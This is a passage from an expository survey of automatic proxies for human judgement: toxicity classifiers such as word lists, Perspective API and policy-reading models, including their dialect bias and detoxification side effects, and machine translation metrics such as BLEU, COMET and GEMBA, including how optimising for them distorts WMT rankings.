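People who post online, unlike those who wrote the documents in a lawsuit, often know that a filter will check their words, and some reword their abuse to get past it. Abuse is also harder to define than relevance to a lawsuit. A senior lawyer can decide whether a memo is relevant, but nobody has the authority to decide whether a rude joke between friends is abusive, and the answer can depend on who is speaking and to whom.

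### Word lists and the C4 corpus

The simplest filters block any message that contains a string from a list. A filter that lists "ass" therefore blocks messages containing "class" or "passage". Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity. Matching only whole words solves it, but a filter that lists "breast" will still block a question about breast cancer. These filters also miss abuse made up of ordinary words, such as a claim that members of an ethnic group "belong in a zoo".

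*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured how a word list affected C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers compiled to train language models. The Google researchers had deleted every page that contained a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which includes "sex" and "porn", was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A word that would be embarrassing as an unrequested suggestion can be normal on a page about health.

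The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, since a long page is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a small sample that the researchers read, 36% of the removed pages mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" weren't offensive or sexual.

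Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The word list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The 42% is less certain than it looks because the dialect estimates came from a statistical model trained on tweets. Such a model strongly associates a reclaimed form of a racial slur with African American English, and that word is itself on the list. A page containing it is therefore more likely both to get the dialect label and to be removed. But many speakers of the dialect use the word in everyday language, so the list would remove much of their harmless writing in any case. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus. They recommend against using word lists to build such collections.

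### Scores learned from human ratings

In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API, a free online service that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

A neural network learns to produce this kind of score from online comments that crowd workers have labelled "very toxic", "toxic", "not sure" or "not toxic". One common method trains the network to predict the share of raters who found a comment toxic, so if seven out of ten did, the target is 0.7. The network needs no list of abusive words because it learns whatever patterns in the comments go with high toxicity ratings, including combinations of words that no programmer would have listed.

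The ratings are themselves a proxy. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable comment that is also likely to make people leave the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, so the network learned a broader definition than the one its users saw.

The score is also easy to misread, because the chance that a comment with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are on the forum. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If the scores are accurate for that collection, a comment there that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic, which means toxic comments are nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. On a forum where only one comment in a hundred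 is toxic, harmless comments outnumber toxic ones 99 to 1, so the odds that a comment scoring 0.9 is toxic are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. A threshold that works well on one forum may flag mostly harmless comments on another.

### Testing for single words

Average accuracy gives little idea of which sentences a classifier gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote 29 sets of short sentences, each testing one ability. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Many of the harmless sentences differ from a hateful one by only a word or two. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped the unclear ones, leaving 3,728.

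They tested Perspective in December 2020. They used its score for attacks on a person's identity, which is closer to hate speech than general toxicity, and counted any sentence scoring above 50% as flagged. The table gives the share of sentences Perspective classified correctly in some of the sets.

| Kind of sentence | Should it be flagged? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hate that includes swearing | Yes | 100% |
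| Harmless swearing | No | 98% |
| Implied insult, such as "belong in a zoo" | Yes | 85% |
| Neutral mention of a group | No | 84% |
| Praise, such as "I love immigrants" | No | 54% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it refers to | No | 28% |
| Criticism that quotes a hateful remark | No | 16% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | No | 4% |

The first three rows show the gain over a word list. A list that contains a swear word flags both hateful and harmless uses of it, and it cannot catch the insult about the zoo. The last row shows a new error. "No Muslim deserves to die" contains no obscenity or slur, so most word lists would let it through, but Perspective flagged nearly every sentence of this kind.

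Röttger and colleagues conclude that the classifiers still partly rely on crude keyword rules, such as treating every slur as hateful. Perspective flagged 66% of the hateful uses of slurs and 72% of the reclaimed uses. The two sets contain different mixes of slurs, so the small difference means little, but the score clearly didn't separate the two uses. Two other classifiers, which the researchers trained on public collections of tweets, had similar trouble with negation and quotation, and did much worse than Perspective on neutral mentions of a group.

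These percentages don't predict how often Perspective would be wrong on a real website, because the researchers deliberately wrote difficult sentences for HateCheck. "I love immigrants" is probably less common in real posts than in the test. But people online quote insults fairly often in order to object to them, and a filter that removes those posts penalizes the person objecting instead of the person who made the insult.

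Performance on ordinary posts also depends heavily on what users want the score to detect. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Politicians can be uncivil without being toxic in Jigsaw's sense, so the low score is partly due to the choice of tool. Another 2025 study they cite found that Perspective detected real-world hate speech very poorly, though better than the classifiers academics had built.

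### African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't rude.

"The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) examined why classifiers wrongly flag harmless tweets in African American English. It studied two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. In the first, with about 25,000 tweets, the label "offensive" had a correlation of 0.42 with features of African American English. A classifier trained on this collection and tested on tweets it hadn't seen wrongly labelled 46% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.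 A classifier trained and tested in the same way on the second collection wrongly labelled 26% of the harmless tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English.

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier was right about 94% of the tweets in African American English and 88% of those in white-aligned English, so by that measure it seemed to favour African American English. Raters had labelled 77% of the whole collection as offensive, and probably an even larger share of the tweets in African American English. Few tweets in the dialect were therefore labelled harmless, and errors on them hardly affected the total. The 46% may even be too low, because the test used the raters' labels as the answer key. If raters wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the test counted that as correct.

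Perspective's own scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in a sample of 100,000 random tweets. The first collection consists of tweets found by searching for terms from a database of hate speech, so it contains unusually many words whose meaning depends on the speaker. The bias is therefore strongest for texts that contain such words and may be hard to notice elsewhere. Still, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic bias in classifiers trained on all five of the Twitter collections it examined, so the problem isn't limited to one team's labels.

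Sap and colleagues also tried to fix the problem at the labelling stage. They asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them that a tweet was probably in African American English, or that its author was probably Black. Workers without this information said that 42.5% of the tweets in that dialect could offend someone. The figure was 33% among workers told the dialect and 30% among those told the author's likely race. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the experiment shows that one extra line of information can shift the human judgements a classifier learns from by about ten percentage points. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the new ratings, so the effect on its errors is unknown.

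### Scores that change after an update

A hosted model can change without its users knowing, whereas edits to a word list are easy to see. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slang and slurs change, but it warned users that it wouldn't announce every update.

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to see how often a language model continues them with something toxic. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues scored the same openings again in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%.

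The new scores may well have been better, but comparing them with old ones can mislead. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published toxicity of 33.2%, and a few months later the same outputs scored 23.6%. If a rival method's outputs had scored 28% on the later date, its inventors could have compared that with the published 33.2% and claimed an improvement, even though their method was worse.

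HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models, had a similar problem. It kept each model's score from the date the model joined, so the scores came from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the original outputs in April 2023, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on one toxicity measure. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so the broad ordering was more stable than the individual ranks.

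They recommend rescoring all outputs on the same date for any comparison. They also recommend that a benchmark keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If the scores for the fixed set have changed, the older results need redoing. Rescoring works only while the service exists and the old outputs are available.

### Steering a model towards low scores

The toxicity scores discussed so far measure or filter what people write. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind used such scores to shape what a language model writes, then asked people whether the result was less toxic.

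They started with a model of 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) trained on C4, which the word list had already filtered. In one method, they removed training pages above a certain Perspective score and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest cutoff, 0.05, left only 22% of the pages. In a second method, they filtered the outputs. The model generated up to four continuations of a prompt, and the program returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They trained a separate classifier for this to avoid using Perspective both to choose the outputs and to grade them. But that classifier was also trained on rated online comments, so it may have shared some of Perspective's mistakes.

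For each prompt the model then wrote 25 continuations. The table shows how often at least one of them scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% |

A third method, which shifts the model's internal states away from predicted toxicity as it generates text, also lowered the scores. By the standards of earlier research, the problem looked almost solved.

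At least three people rated the toxicity of each of 300 continuations per model, and their average ratings broadly agreed with Perspective's. So the steering did reduce toxicity, and Perspective's scores still partly tracked it.

Of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective, people found far fewer toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the filtering became stricter. After the strongest measures, most of these texts were false positives. Many simply mentioned an identity. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

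Part of this would happen even if the classifier had stayed as accurate as before, because steering leaves fewer toxic texts for it to flag correctly. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 50 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 40 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones, so its precision is roughly 80%. If steering cuts the number of toxic texts to two, it flags one or two of those and still about 10 harmless ones, so its precision drops to about 14%.

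This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, because the score was a good guide at first and became a poor one only near the end. But a team that kept lowering the score would mostly teach its model not to write the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering it further would make the text any less toxic to readers.

The filtering had already raised the model's loss on some texts, meaning that it predicted them less well. The strictest training filter raised the loss on ordinary text to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of the size. Loss rose more for text about women than for text about men, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, it rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African American English worse than white-aligned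 tweets, and filtering widened the gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), a parallel study that also measured how well detoxified models predict harmless tweets, reports similar results.

Low loss doesn't prove that a group is safe from this, especially with an output filter. Welbl and colleagues show that if the filter accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's texts, the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

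−(1/n) ln ε.

For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts at least one text in four, the limit is about 0.014, far below typical losses of 2 to 5. Even a filter that rejected every text mentioning a female actor would stay within this limit. The model could still predict such texts, but users would hardly ever see one.

Perspective's dialect bias also affected the evaluation. When the prompts were tweets, the model with the strictest training filter produced at least one continuation with a high toxicity score for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of the white-aligned ones. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found no clear difference in toxicity. A team with only the automatic scores would have concluded that its model was more toxic towards one group of users, and might have responded by filtering that group's language more strictly.

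Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. If a project does both, the filter removes text that Perspective wrongly flags, and the evaluation can't detect the loss because a model that never produces such text scores better.

### Models that read a policy

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate product of this kind. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' recommendation to rescore old outputs. Later researchers will still have a fixed record for comparison, because Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million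 pieces of text from 77 collections.

Many users will probably switch to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread for people who run forums on the Discourse software, users who asked about the shutdown were advised to use the software's language-model features instead. The site's owner can write a policy describing what is forbidden, with definitions and exceptions, and the program sends it to the model with every post.

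OpenAI released two models for this job in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as reasoning models that interpret the developer's own policy when they classify text. They output their reasoning as well as a verdict, according to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (OpenAI, 2025). If the owner of a gaming forum wants to allow "I'll kill you in the next round", they can add a sentence to the policy, whereas a classifier like Perspective would need new ratings and retraining. The policy could also allow quoting an insult to condemn it, a kind of sentence that Perspective usually got wrong in HateCheck.

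The published accuracy figures are modest. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. The test probably requires several correct verdicts on each text, which would make the score lower than the accuracy on a single policy. If it requires five and errors are independent, a model that gets each one right 86% of the time would score about 47%. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. A large site with stable rules and many past decisions may therefore be better off training its own classifier, while a small forum with no labelled data gains more from a model that takes its written policy as input.

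Anyone can download these models, so a site can keep the same copy for years, and its verdicts won't change because of someone else's update. That fixes one of Perspective's problems. A hosted service doesn't guarantee the same model over time. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI's separate moderation service offers its model under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change.

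The policy can change too, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its model. Two papers could both report "toxicity according to gpt-oss-safeguard" while using different definitions. Even with one definition, the wording may matter. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's tests of relevance judgements, competent people who started from the same guidelines wrote prompts that performed very differently. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the online-safety organisation ROOST, advises on how long a policy should be, which suggests that length also affects the results.

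Dialect bias could also carry over, since these models learned from web text and human judgements much as the older ones did. A policy can include the kind of information that Sap and colleagues gave their workers, such as a note that certain words are harmless in African American English. But the model often receives only the post, and the same word can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. Before relying on such a note, a site could test harmless posts in several dialects with a few rewordings of the policy, counting how many the model flags in each dialect and how many verdicts change with the wording.

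## Scoring machine translation

Developers of translation software need to know whether each new version is better than the last. Paying careful bilingual readers to check every version costs too much, so developers estimate those readers' judgement with an automatic metric, a program that scores each translation. For many years the usual metric was a deterministic rule that counts matching words. Many developers now use trained models or prompt a large language model to grade the translations.

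Developers also use metrics to pick training data, choose among several drafts of a translation, or supply the reward that a system learns from. When they later use the same metric to grade the system, they are grading translations that were already selected or shaped to score well on it.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002. It compares a translation with a reference, which is a translation of the same text by a professional. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it computes the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. A sequence counts at most as often as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" doesn't help. If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares, the score is

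BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP is a brevity penalty. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only the few words most likely to be correct. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. An eight-word translation with a ten-word reference keeps 78% of its score. People usually multiply the final score by 100.

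Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the report was published", and two systems produce these translations.

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister resigned on Thursday after the report was published | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 66 |
| The minister stepped down on Tuesday after the report came out | 7/11 | 5/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 40 |

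The translation with the wrong day scores much higher than the correct paraphrase. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so replacing a word with its opposite lowers the score exactly as much as replacing it with a synonym. Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set, which partly evens this out, but a system that regularly words things differently from the professional is still at a disadvantage. A similar metric, chrF, counts shared sequences of letters, so it gives partial credit when only a word's ending differs.

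### COMET and GEMBA

Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained a model to predict people's ratings of a translation from the source text, the translation and the reference. As *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes, an encoder (a network trained on text in many languages) first turns each token of the three texts into a list of numbers. The program pools these into one list per text, and a smaller network predicts a rating from the three lists. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, so "stepped down" lowers the rating only slightly where the reference has "resigned". Rei and colleagues trained versions on three kinds of human judgement: direct scores, the amount of editing a translation needed, and errors marked by annotators. BLEURT, MetricX and XCOMET are also trained metrics, as is CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that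 needs no reference.

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, asked GPT models to grade translations without any training, a method they call GEMBA. The prompt, which *When LLMs Struggle* (2025) reprints, asks for a number from 0 to 100, where 0 means "no meaning preserved" and 100 means "perfect meaning and grammar". Of the nine GPT versions tested, only GPT-3.5 and larger models worked. The method ranked whole translation systems with state-of-the-art accuracy on three language pairs from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition for translation systems and metrics.

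GEMBA's results still depend on the judging model. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested GEMBA on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. With a strong judge, reviewing the riskiest 10% of translations would have caught 82% of the major errors identified by a panel. In the set that the author labelled, reviewing the same share would have caught only 47%.

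### Agreement with human judges

The WMT metrics competition tests whether each metric ranks translation systems as people do. The title of the report on the 2022 round recommended that researchers stop using BLEU. By the 2024 round, described in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Mathur, Lo and colleagues, 2024), most of the interest was in translations by large language models.

That round used a measure called soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on people's scores gives a number between 0 and 1, p_h, showing how clearly one system outscores the other. The same test on the metric's scores gives p_m. The metric's result for the pair is 1 − |p_h − p_m|, and its overall result is the average over all pairs.

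Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues computed this for 2024 data in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (2025). Every pair included Unbabel's Tower-v2 system. The last column instead shows the share of pairs of single translations that the metric ranked in the same order as people did.

| Metric | All system pairs | Pairs of strong systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 | 0.455 |
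| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.496 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 | 0.497 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.487 |

A useless metric that returned 0.5 for every pair of systems would score at least 0.5, so chrF is only slightly better than a useless metric, and the learned metrics are far ahead of it. Their advantage is much smaller on single translations, whose scores are the ones used to choose among drafts or train a system. The figures for single translations understate the metrics' accuracy, because a pair that people rated equally counts as an error unless the metric also gives both translations the same score.

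The size of the advantage also depends on who supplies the judgements. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared the metrics from the 2020 competition with judgements based on marked errors instead of WMT's original ratings, and the ranking of the metrics changed completely. In most of the paper's comparisons, BLEU and the other simple metrics did about as well as the average entry. A learned metric at that time could easily be no better than word counting, so a developer had to pick a good one.

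### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation systems usually use beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable partial translations and extends them until one is complete. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead uses a metric to choose the translation.

The program first samples many translations of the sentence, for example 100. It takes one of them as the candidate, treats every sample in turn as if it were the reference, and computes the metric's score each time. The candidate's result is the average of these scores. The program does this for all the samples and outputs the one with the highest average. In symbols, for a source sentence x, a candidate h, a set of samples S and a metric u, the program picks the h that maximises

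(1/|S|) × Σ u(x, h, h′), summed over all h′ in S.

The right translation isn't known in advance, but one that resembles most of the plausible translations is unlikely to be badly wrong. Choosing a translation this way also optimises for the metric, so a sample with a kind of error that hardly affects the score can still be chosen for its other qualities.

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for weaknesses in the metric COMET. They trained two translation systems, one from German to English and one from English to German, and sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 sentences per direction. They then used different metrics to select among the samples. For a sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, COMET selected "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980". For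 another, it selected a translation that misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene". COMET selected such translations even when most of the samples had the right number or name.

Amrhein and Sennrich counted wrong numbers by comparing the digits in the source and the translation automatically, then checking the mismatches by hand. The share of numbers that were wrong was 4.4% with BLEU as the metric, 4.6% with chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words), and 7.2% with COMET. It was highest, at 16.6%, with a later COMET model trained on errors marked by experts. Names were also translated less accurately with COMET, at least into German, where the F1 score for names was 54%, compared with about 62% with BLEU or chrF++ and 70% with beam search.

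They also measured the weakness directly by changing one detail in a professional translation and recording how far its average COMET score against the 100 samples fell. The score fell by an average of 0.037 when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a name and 0.232 when they changed an ordinary noun. The scores of two professional translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, so slightly better phrasing can easily make up for a wrong year. All the drops were larger when good human references replaced the samples, but changing a number still lowered the score least. BLEU and chrF++ penalised wrong numbers and names more than wrong nouns.

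An earlier WMT test had not exposed the problem because COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one with altered numbers. A tiny penalty for wrong numbers is enough to pass that test, where the two translations differ in little else, but it isn't enough when COMET compares 100 samples that differ in many ways.

Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair COMET by adding about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names to its 640,000 training examples. They lowered the human ratings of the altered translations by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Retraining barely changed how well COMET agreed with people about whole translation systems. With the largest penalty, the new model was more sensitive to several kinds of errors in numbers and names than to the same errors in nouns, but it still lowered the score too little for a single wrong digit. The translations it chose had more accurate numbers and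 names than those chosen by the original COMET, though usually less accurate than those chosen with BLEU or chrF++. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder represents different numbers almost identically, which resembles the explanation for speech programs that misread numbers.

The experiment covered one language pair and two older COMET models, so newer metrics may do better. It still shows that adding examples of a known error to the training data may not be enough to remove it.

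### Tuning and grading with related metrics

Pombal and colleagues call it metric interference when developers build a system with a metric and then grade it with the same metric or a related one. They studied two common cases.

In the milder case, researchers used each metric to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of ten million, then trained a small model on each selection. Each metric generally scored the model trained on its own selection highest. But most metrics, including BLEU and chrF, also scored the models trained on selected data above one trained on a random sample. The improvement was therefore probably real, although it was hard to tell which metric had selected the best data.

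Minimum Bayes risk decoding produced a stronger effect. A smaller version of Tower-v2 translated from English into Chinese, either by taking the most probable token at each step or by using a metric to select one of 20 samples. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Translation chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 | 43.2 | 44.5 |
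| COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
| BLEU | 87.2 | 72.8 | 1.43 | 43.0 | 44.3 |

Normally, when one system beats another by more than one COMET point, people prefer it more than 90% of the time. Here the gain comes with a loss of about four BLEU points. That loss alone doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase also lowers BLEU. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at competition data with human ratings and found the same distortion. When COMET had been used to choose the translations, its scores were too high compared with the human ratings.

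COMET and chrF still agreed on whether the translation had improved for about 63% of sentences. The distortion came from a minority of sentences, mostly those where COMET's score rose and chrF's fell. Where chrF's score stayed the same, COMET's rose by almost two points on average.

Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2 chose the translations from Chinese into English, its own average grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and the chrF score from 49.8 to 47.0.

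### The WMT rankings of 2024 and 2025

In WMT's main competition, the organisers first rank the systems automatically and then have people judge a selection of them. *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) presented the 2024 automatic ranking, which the human evaluation would replace. Unbabel entered Tower-v2 that year and used COMET to choose its translations. According to Pombal and colleagues, Tower-v2 came first in all eleven language pairs in the automatic ranking but not in the human one. For example, people ranked GPT-4 best from English into Chinese.

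The organisers expected this kind of bias in 2025 and combined five metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) lists them as XCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and a version of GEMBA with two separate judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. In the combined automatic ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in all but one of the language pairs that humans also evaluated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports a quite different human ranking, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The table compares the two systems on translations from English. The best possible automatic rank is 1, and the human scores are out of 100.

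| Into | Shy, automatic rank | Gemini, automatic rank | Shy, human score | Gemini, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for high-scoring outputs. The scores came from a larger version of XCOMET and from GEMBA with DeepSeek V3 as the judge. Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain the gap. Other systems that had used metrics in training or selection also dropped in the human ranking. Even so, Shy did better than Gemini in Chinese, shared the top group in Italian and Korean, and was the best of the smaller open systems in ten language pairs.

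The published tables also allow a rough check of the combined ranking as a whole. Among the systems that people judged in Czech, the automatic and human rankings agree on the order of about 80% of pairs. For Egyptian Arabic they agree on only 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

Many systems probably wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Metrics such as CometKiwi receive no label for the target language, so they can't detect the wrong variety. GEMBA's prompt names the language, and with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its five highest-scoring systems were the five that people ranked highest. With the same prompt, Command A gave its highest score to Algharb, which people scored at 3.2 out of 100. Of the five metrics, only GEMBA with GPT-4.1 largely identified the good systems, and averaging it with the other four obscured that result.

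### Why more metrics didn't fix it

Averaging metrics works well when their errors are independent. Suppose five metrics have errors of equal size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then ρ + (1 − ρ)/5 times that of a single metric. If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error (the standard deviation) by 55%, but if ρ is 0.75, the reduction is only 11%.

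Learned metrics tend to share errors because their developers build them in similar ways and train them on similar human ratings. A weakness in the ratings or the encoder can affect several metrics at once. The metrics can still disagree a lot about individual texts. For about a quarter of the paragraphs in the 2025 data, the metrics' rankings differed by at least 60% of the full ranking. These disagreements partly cancel out over a whole test set, but a shared preference for a certain style does not.

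For the same reason, grading with a different metric from the one used for tuning may not help. In the 2024 comparison, XCOMET and MetricX ranked Tower-v2 no more accurately than COMET, the metric Unbabel used to select its translations.

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a method for correcting the affected metric. It learns to predict COMET's scores from those of other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected. It then predicts the scores COMET would normally have given the suspect translations. Over all system pairs, its accuracy was 0.8278, against 0.8277 for plain COMET, which is no practical difference. For pairs of strong systems it did slightly better, 0.685 against 0.678. Some variants reached 0.866 over all pairs, but picking the best of many variants on the same test data exaggerates its advantage.

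A new metric may also stop being independent of the systems it scores once their developers know about it. The WMT organisers included GEMBA partly to reduce the bias towards systems that use a metric to choose among drafts, but some teams then trained on GEMBA.

Human evaluation is the most convincing fix, because no team could train against the annotators. In 2025, annotators for most languages marked each error as minor or major, then gave the paragraph a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the scores more reliable. For Korean and for Japanese-to-Chinese translation, professional translators also assigned each error to a category, and a formula computed the score.

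Human evaluation takes a lot of work. The Italian evaluation took roughly 215 hours, with 7,740 annotations at about 100 seconds each. The results can also be noisy. The correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. Some Serbian annotators marked every word of a paragraph as wrong because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores for such paragraphs ranged from 10 to 90 points.

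The automatic ranking also influences which systems people judge. There were places for about 18 systems per language pair. The organisers gave eight to the small open systems with the best automatic scores and filled the rest by automatic score too. In Egyptian Arabic, people gave IRB-MT 51.9 points and Shy 3.2, but IRB-MT's automatic score was so poor that it was judged only because of the places reserved for small systems. Llama 4 Maverick had a similar automatic score but no reserved place, so people did not rate it.

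### BLEU under the same pressure

These failures don't make BLEU the better choice. Developers optimised for BLEU too, for instance by keeping whichever version of a system scored highest on it. Translations that a program selects by BLEU tend to be too short. BLEU also matched human judgements less closely to begin with, so a developer who went back to it would accept more errors in ordinary use to avoid some that appear when systems are optimised for the metric.

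Selecting by a learned metric can also make translations better. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a human evaluation in which people preferred translations chosen with BLEURT to those from beam search, and BLEURT clearly did better than the word-counting metrics. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, choosing translations by BLEU didn't raise their BLEU scores.

Simple metrics remain useful where nobody has tested the learned ones. For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the WMT organisers used only chrF++, which ranked about 84% of system pairs in the same order as human judges did. The agreement was this high partly because the systems differed so much in quality, with human scores ranging from 1.7 to 94.9. The lowest score was for Shy, which came first in the automatic rankings for every other language pair.

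A fixed rule can also catch a specific kind of error that a learned metric misses. The digit comparison that Amrhein and Sennrich used to find COMET's wrong numbers could check any translation before publication. It would raise some false alarms, as it did for about 3% of numbers in their study, for example when "3 pm" became "15:00".

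## Checking mathematical answers

Unlike a sentence to be translated, a mathematical problem usually has one right answer, but a fixed rule can still fail to recognize that answer because people can write it in many ways. For example, "1/2", "0.5" and "one half" are the same number, yet a program that compares characters treats them as three different answers.

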